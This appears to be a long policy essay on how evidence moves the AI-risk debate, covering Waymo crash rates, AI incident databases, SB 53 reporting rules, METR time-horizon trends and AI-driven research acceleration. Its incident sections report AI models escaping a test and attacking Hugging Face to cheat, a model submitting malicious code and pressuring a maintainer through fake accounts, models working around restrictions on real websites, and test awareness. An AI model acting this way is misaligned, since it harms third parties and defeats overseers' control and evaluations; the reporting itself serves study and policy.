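American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report even minor crashes. Waymo counts every reported crash that injured anyone, whoever was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports, which are less complete. Federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 (3.77 × 0.68) and the reduction about 74 per cent.

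Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. A Waymo that collides with a human driver after 100 miles has done no worse than they did, but it would look twice as dangerous compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both its own cars and human drivers.

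Waymo also compares its cars with people driving in the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would mislead. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

Waymo's own researchers developed these methods and published them in a peer-reviewed journal, and the company posts its data so that others can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, separately analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), it found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but a higher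 rate in Austin. Waymo's figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results are compatible because they cover different years and the institute included crashes that injured nobody.

The institute has some connection to Waymo, whose page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Safety Research Partners". Quartz (2026) reported another reservation, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Neither point gives much reason to doubt that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on the streets where they operate.

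### A ban that the crash rate didn't prevent

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the department objected to "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite corrective action. Waymo replied that the incidents near Burlingame involved no injuries or collisions. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company also paused its freeway service in other states, and the ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had interrupted its freeway rides in California.

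The department and the company could both be right. The department was worried that a car might hit workers next time, and Waymo's 82 per cent figure doesn't measure that risk. A car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes, so it slightly improves the crash rate. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways.

Other conduct is left out of the data in the same way. In March a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge noted that such delays rarely appear in the crash reports that companies send to the federal government.

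The department did not restrict Waymo's service on city streets, where the crash data apply. The data can support a secondary belief about injuries on those streets, but regulators could not use them to decide how much unpredictable behaviour to tolerate elsewhere.

### Counting incidents without a denominator

The best-known records of general-purpose AI incidents are two public databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) recounts that Sean McGregor started one of them, the AI Incident Database, on the model of aviation, where reporting accidents and near misses has helped make flying much safer. The database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Volunteers send in cases, mostly news articles they have come across, and human editors decide what to include.

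The other database is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It automatically collects clusters of news articles and uses language models to sort them. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the first database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also held 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to incidents. Part of the gap arises because the monitor treats articles published more than four days apart as separate events, so a lawsuit reported months after an injury can be counted as a second incident.

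A rising count in either database is hard to interpret because it combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If people use AI three times as much, each use becomes half as dangerous, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harm, the incident count triples (3 × 0.5 × 2). A reader who saw only the count would think AI was getting more dangerous.

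The share recorded also varies widely between kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to AI, make a record and disclose it, and then the people running the database have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. Suppose a shocking chatbot failure in the United States has a 90 per cent chance of clearing each hurdle, and a biased credit-scoring system in a country where few people speak English has a 50 per cent chance. The chatbot failure would enter the database 53 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>6</sup>) and the credit-scoring case less than 2 per cent of the time (0.5<sup>6</sup>). These percentages are invented, but a bias in this direction is a serious problem for the present-harms camp, which worries about the slow, widespread harms that are hardest to record. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*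 (2025) found that 46.9 per cent of incidents in a third database, AIAAIC, came from the United States and 5.9 per cent from China.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm for chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm or fail to discourage it. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for the United States in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

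They then made a separate estimate from OpenAI's published figures on how often users raise the subject and how well its models respond. By this estimate, chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The present-harms camp could cite the rise in number and the pro-development camp the fall in rate, and neither would be misusing the data. But Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish. They put the chance that use had grown while harm per use fell at only 59 per cent. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend, since attackers don't report how often they try.

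Classifying individual cases is more reliable than counting them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) had two coders label 1,901 incidents and measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was about 0.9 for the type of risk, but as low as 0.66 for which organisation had deployed the system. Deployers are harder to label because naming one comes close to assigning blame. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, for example, the AI Incident Database listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers.

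High agreement between coders doesn't make a record accurate, because both may be relying on the same incomplete news story. People also disagree about what belongs in a database. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects that the AIAAIC database includes smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre. The entry may fit the database's rules, since the last two letters of AIAAIC stand for "Incidents and Controversies", but it would inflate a count of harm from AI systems.

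### What companies have to report

Compulsory reports could fill some of these gaps, because developers hold logs that journalists never see. The table sets out the reporting duties in California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. For SB 53, it uses the text enacted in September 2025, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 53 | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Act: high-risk systems |
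|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Providers | Providers and deployers |
| What | "Critical safety incidents" | "Serious incidents" | "Serious incidents" |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office | National authorities |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay" | Usually 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms |
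| What becomes public | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |

The European definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it can cover some discrimination. Mengesha and colleagues still think it leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and the widest of these duties depends on that category.

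SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and the second is loss of control of a model. Both count only if someone dies or is hurt. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

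An incident in July 2026 showed how much these definitions leave out. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find information that would help them cheat. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that some 700 AI agents took part. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. LawAI, a research institute, thought it was far from clear whether the laws in California, New York and Illinois required a report. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

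California's first yearly summary could therefore leave out the best-known AI incident of the year. Even a complete summary would give numbers without names or details, so outsiders could not check a case or link it to a particular model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) supports the law as a way to generate evidence, but says California still has to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

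### Claude's unintended actions

Two more sets of incidents that year involved Anthropic's Claude models. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

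The institute then replayed the scenario, which is impossible with most accidents. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested, so their better record is hard to interpret. Replays let researchers estimate a rate from a single incident, but only for one artificial situation.

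On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

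In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October account. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that notices nothing for two months hasn't missed the deadline. A false tip that injures nobody probably wouldn't count as a reportable incident anyway.

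### Who changed their position

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In a joint statement, legislators who already wanted stricter rules stressed that researchers might be unable to stop their models from "going rogue" (quoted in KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

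These shifts appear to be bigger than any that a benchmark or trial has produced, and they followed an event that nobody had turned into a rate. This fits LawAI's hope that observing real incidents can help resolve "both political and empirical disagreements" better than it fits the hypothesis about quantitative data. However, OpenAI and Newsom may have changed their positions without changing their beliefs, since OpenAI had a reputation to repair and Newsom was responding to public alarm. Sabatier and Weible list shocks of this kind as a path to policy change separate from learning.

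The incidents are hard to deny because the companies disclosed them themselves. The camps can still explain them differently, as they do with the deceptive behaviour that researchers had already observed. The risk-focused camp can treat the incidents as an early warning, while someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view could reply that the incidents did limited damage and that Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access. The incidents bear directly on a secondary belief about whether current models stay within their instructions, and only indirectly on the policy core belief about loss of control.

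Crash rates rest on a shared theory, since nobody disputes that fewer injuries per mile is better. Incident counts for general-purpose AI don't yet even have an accepted method, though people seem to want one. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 professionals in industry, research and policy, and 42 said they would use trend estimates if they could trust them.

### Four years without a catastrophe

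Nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe of the kind the risk-focused camp fears, but this is much weaker evidence of safety than Waymo's record. Suppose one person thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent a year and another thinks it is 0.1 per cent. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT. The first person would have put the chance of no catastrophe in that time at 66 per cent (0.9<sup>4</sup>), and the second at 99.6 per cent (0.999<sup>4</sup>). Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should now favour the second by only about 60 to 40.

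Even that overstates the evidence, because it assumes the danger is the same every year. Most people in the risk-focused camp expect catastrophe from systems much more capable than those of 2023. They too would have predicted early years without one, so its absence can't favour either side. Waymo's injury records can be compared over time because its new cars drive on much the same streets as its old ones and injuries are common enough. Developers, however, keep giving new AI models abilities and access that earlier ones never had. The absence of a disaster does count against anyone who thought the models of 2023 were likely to cause one.

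Smaller failures are more informative because they are more common. If developers published how many tasks each model carried out in real use and how often it broke a restriction, under a definition fixed in advance, outsiders could see whether the rate rises or falls as models become more capable. The two camps expect different results.

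## Trend measurements and the pace of AI research

Researchers measure AI progress by scoring successive models on one scale and plotting the scores against release dates. The slope matters in the dispute over AI risk because many forecasts of catastrophe assume that AI will soon speed up its own development.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

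METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then try each task six times. From the results, METR fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes people a time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

The number β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 4.8 hours would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a 1.2-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 19.2-hour one.

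A horizon of 4.8 hours refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

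Most of the tasks are self-contained software problems that a program can grade. The human times are closer to a new freelancer's than to those of someone who knows the project well. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revised set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and had to estimate how long the other 26 would take.

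The uncertainty is therefore large for the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Within that interval, the horizon could have barely grown since Opus 4.5 or doubled nearly four times. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

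The fitted curve can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had a 50 per cent horizon of only 59 minutes. Its failure on every task lasting two to four hours lowered the whole curve.

The growth rate of the horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. If METR underestimates every human time by the same factor, it underestimates every model's horizon by that factor too, so the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same.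 An error that grew with the length of the task would change the growth rate. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

In November METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks, which resulted in the paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

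### The same past, different futures

The measured trend depends on which tasks METR includes and which models it counts. The table gives the doubling time before and after METR revised its tasks in January 2026.

| Models counted | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of period. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess was that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then held the record at about 4.8 hours, so reaching 24 would take a fivefold increase, or 2.3 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 5). At seven months per doubling, that would take about 16 months and miss the end of the year by several months, while at four months per doubling it would take about nine months and fall within the year. By March, after the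 estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the guess was much too low.

People can also agree on the recent doubling time but disagree about how long it will last. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have recently put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that training takes up a large share of their computing budgets, they can no longer expand it as quickly.

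Past data can't rule out such a slowdown. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its early results much better than a straight line, but the first part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too. If horizons level off at 100 hours, and growth slows in proportion to how much of that ceiling models have reached, a five-hour horizon would be growing only 5 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which is too wide for anyone to have detected that difference.

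The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so the index can be used to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Its points are harder to interpret than hours, because nobody can say how much more useful a ten-point gain makes a model. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on its staff's work and that none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of employees.

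Some forecasters use the index to estimate the time horizons of models that METR hasn't measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also double every four months, they stay about 20 months behind the benchmark, which would hardly reassure someone who fears rapid progress. Naam argues that the gap is growing, and says OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the benchmark trend will become a less and less reliable guide to real work, but four months is too short a period to be confident about it.

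### A workshop on AI that builds AI

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed, day-and-a-half workshop on how far AI R&D automation could go. It brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts from leading companies, government, universities and civil society. Kapoor took part, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped write the workshop's report, so the report drew on both the normal-technology camp and people who expect superintelligence soon.

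*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a good deal of agreement among participants. Leading companies were already using their best models to develop better ones, often before releasing them. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another participant had used AI to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Participants broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, was possible and that governments should prepare for it, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was.

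Most people with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people in every field. This view rests on a model of automation in which AI does a growing share of AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, and problems that seem hard at first are soon solved.

The other group expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. This could happen in several ways. AI might take over more and more of the research, but each advance might require too much additional effort or computing power to keep the process going. AI might automate coding and experiments but not the choice of research programmes, so progress would be limited by how quickly people could make those choices. Or people might keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do. In that case, progress could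 be very fast, but people would remain central to it.

The groups also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies. Some participants thought an AI able to do AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data for each field, or would have to learn by trial and error, as human experts often do. An AI drug designer that has to wait for each laboratory result before planning the next experiment saves little time by thinking faster. Such delays could give governments time to respond.

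Toner and colleagues proposed three kinds of indicator to show which way things were going.

| Kind of indicator | Examples | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Long tasks; "messy" tasks; learning new skills on the fly | Hard to measure; no direct evidence of automated research |
| Tests of AI research skills | Engineering; running experiments; having ideas; setting strategy | Unlike real working conditions; hard to design for ideas and strategy |
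| Signs inside companies | Spending and hiring; size of tasks given to AI; gap between internal and public models; speed of progress; researchers' impressions | May come late; companies may keep them secret |

METR's time horizon was one of the few existing measures participants could recommend. They wanted companies to disclose more, perhaps sharing sensitive details only with governments. Some participants with government experience warned that strict rules could backfire, because companies that now share information informally might let their lawyers decide what to release.

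Even so, Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement, because each group's assumptions let it explain away contrary results. For example, AI models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software and predict that the problem would soon disappear. When AI automated more tasks, people who expected fast progress could say that this would speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expected slow progress could reply that AI had taken the tasks that were easiest to describe and check, and would soon run out of them.

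### How both groups can explain a doubling

Suppose a company finds that its research is going twice as fast because of AI. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how both groups could have expected this. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

If AI does half the work almost instantly, *a* is 0.5 and *a*/*s* is close to zero, so the speed-up is 2.

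Someone who expects slow progress would say that AI has taken over the half of research work that is easy to check, while people still do the other half at the old speed. AI's half already takes almost no time, so making AI faster at it can't speed up research much more. On this view, research will continue at twice its old pace but won't keep accelerating.

Someone who expects fast progress would say that AI's share of the work will grow, because the company now develops better models twice as quickly and those models can take over more of it. The speed-up is 4 times when AI does 75 per cent of the work, 10 times at 90 per cent, and 100 times at 99 per cent. On this account, the doubling is an early stage of explosive growth in the pace of research.

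A second measurement would only partly settle the disagreement. If the speed-up were still twofold after a year, people expecting an explosion could blame a temporary shortage of computing power. If it had risen to fourfold, their opponents could say that research had not yet reached the tasks AI can't do. Knowing which tasks people still do, and whether AI is taking those over as well, would be more useful, but outsiders rarely see this information.

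### What METR found at Anthropic

Soon afterwards, METR was able to look for such evidence at Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

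The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

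METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so even full publication might not have ended the argument. In the Six Cities reanalysis, independent researchers also worked with data the public couldn't see, but they could publish their test results in detail.

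There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. It accepted no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it criticised the redactions even though it could lose access in future as a result. In May, METR (2026) had also said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

Anthropic's public statements were more reassuring than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that in the private version the company estimated a factor just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*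 (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers soon fitted the doubling into different models. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, published the most alarming calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better software and more computing power both improve AI, so if software alone caused the doubling, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps by as much as three. Cotra then assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

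software progress = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power is fixed, doubling software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Useful ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimated that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as productive. If the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

But someone who expects slow progress could use the same calculation. If researchers are ten times as productive and overall progress has only doubled, something other than labour must be limiting it. In Cotra's formula, that limit is computing power, which more labour can only partly overcome.

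Others questioned the shape of the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had already argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a jump with no later acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) dprkay accepts that point, so they agree that growth has accelerated but disagree about how much.

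### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

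The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements are hard to reconcile but don't strictly contradict each other. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. AI would then be a major factor in its gains without accelerating them. The company may also have changed its view within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking imprecisely.

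The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much AI helps. In July, METR (2026) used Anthropic's code output and several assumptions to estimate that AI had more than doubled the productivity of the company's researchers, but it warned that much of the extra code might have little value. The developers who felt faster with AI but worked more slowly are another reason for caution.

An outsider can reasonably accept that AI does much of the coding at Anthropic and Google, and that Anthropic's scores on its own index have risen faster than before. Accepting METR's estimate of how much AI contributed requires trusting METR, and accepting Google's claim of no acceleration requires trusting Google, since no outside group appears to have examined its data in the same way. The companies may also be at different stages, so one result can't refute the other.

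### Forecasts that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. That December it replaced the model behind the scenario and moved its forecast for the full automation of coding about three years later, mostly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could automate coding completely. During 2026 the project moved its dates earlier as measured progress accelerated.

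In these trend measurements, the effects of new data are hard to separate from the effects of changes in method. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. The revision made the trend look steeper, so a forecaster who responded to the shorter doubling time was responding partly to METR's choice of tasks.

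METR's work at Anthropic estimates how much AI speeds up research before full automation, which bears directly on the assumption that had moved the forecast back. Mowshowitz thought this work put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and reported that many people now expected faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and a co-author of the CSET report, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

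Most of these people were already worried about advanced AI, so this is better evidence of learning within the risk-focused camp than between camps. Kapoor called METR's more open-ended tests a welcome change and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Naam's criticism of the forecasts came out two weeks after METR's report on Anthropic.

The time horizon itself is more widely accepted. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and the mixed group at the CSET workshop recommended tracking it. Critics such as Naam accept that it measures performance on benchmarks but object to using it to predict performance on real work. METR's estimate for Anthropic is less likely to gain such acceptance while the best evidence for it remains secret.

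The camps have no agreed theory of how faster research on well-specified tasks affects the rest of research. Trend data can change a secondary belief about how quickly models are improving at software, but they are relevant to the policy core belief about how dangerous advanced AI is only given further assumptions about bottlenecks and what AI can do outside the laboratory.

Waiting for more decisive data has its own risk. Toner and colleagues arranged the tasks of AI research as a ladder that rises from engineering to experiments, ideas and then strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and warned that clear evidence of progress at the top of the ladder might not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggested measuring how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next.

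## How far near-term findings bear on long-term risk

People who accept the same test scores, trials and trend lines may still give very different odds of a catastrophe decades from now. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to find out how much near-term evidence could change those estimates. It asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to look for events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds about the rest of the century.

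### Eight weeks of argument

Few participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed their minds. Some readers of the results suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other for long enough, or that nobody had made the case for AI risk well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these explanations in a follow-up study, which they described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a 2025 *Risk Analysis* article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

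Eleven participants were "sceptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned group. In April and May 2023 the two groups read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

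Both groups estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, would keep the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The arguments caused little of even this change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments or the public had started to take AI risk seriously.

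Each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Both distrusted predictions that relied on a long chain of specific events, but the sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, while the concerned group thought many would have to go right for people to survive.

The sceptics were mostly forecasters rather than members of a policy coalition. The researchers chose them because they reasoned carefully and were willing to collaborate, and several thought that even a 1 per cent risk was serious. One wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were "too damn high". The study is therefore weak evidence about how lobbyists for the pro-development camp would respond, though it would be surprising if they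 were easier to persuade.

Stubbornness of this kind also appears in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had collaborated with their opponents in this way. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

### What an answer is worth

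Rosenberg and colleagues compared possible cruxes by measuring how much a person would learn from the answer to a question. The measure averages over both possible answers, because an event that would transform someone's view is a poor crux if that person is almost certain it won't happen.

Let *p* be the chance a person gives to the event and *r* that person's current estimate of the risk. The estimate would become *r*<sub>1</sub> if the event happened and *r*<sub>0</sub> if it didn't. Then:

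value = *p* × D(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*) + (1 − *p*) × D(*r*<sub>0</sub>, *r*)

D(*x*, *r*) = *x* log(*x*/*r*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *r*))

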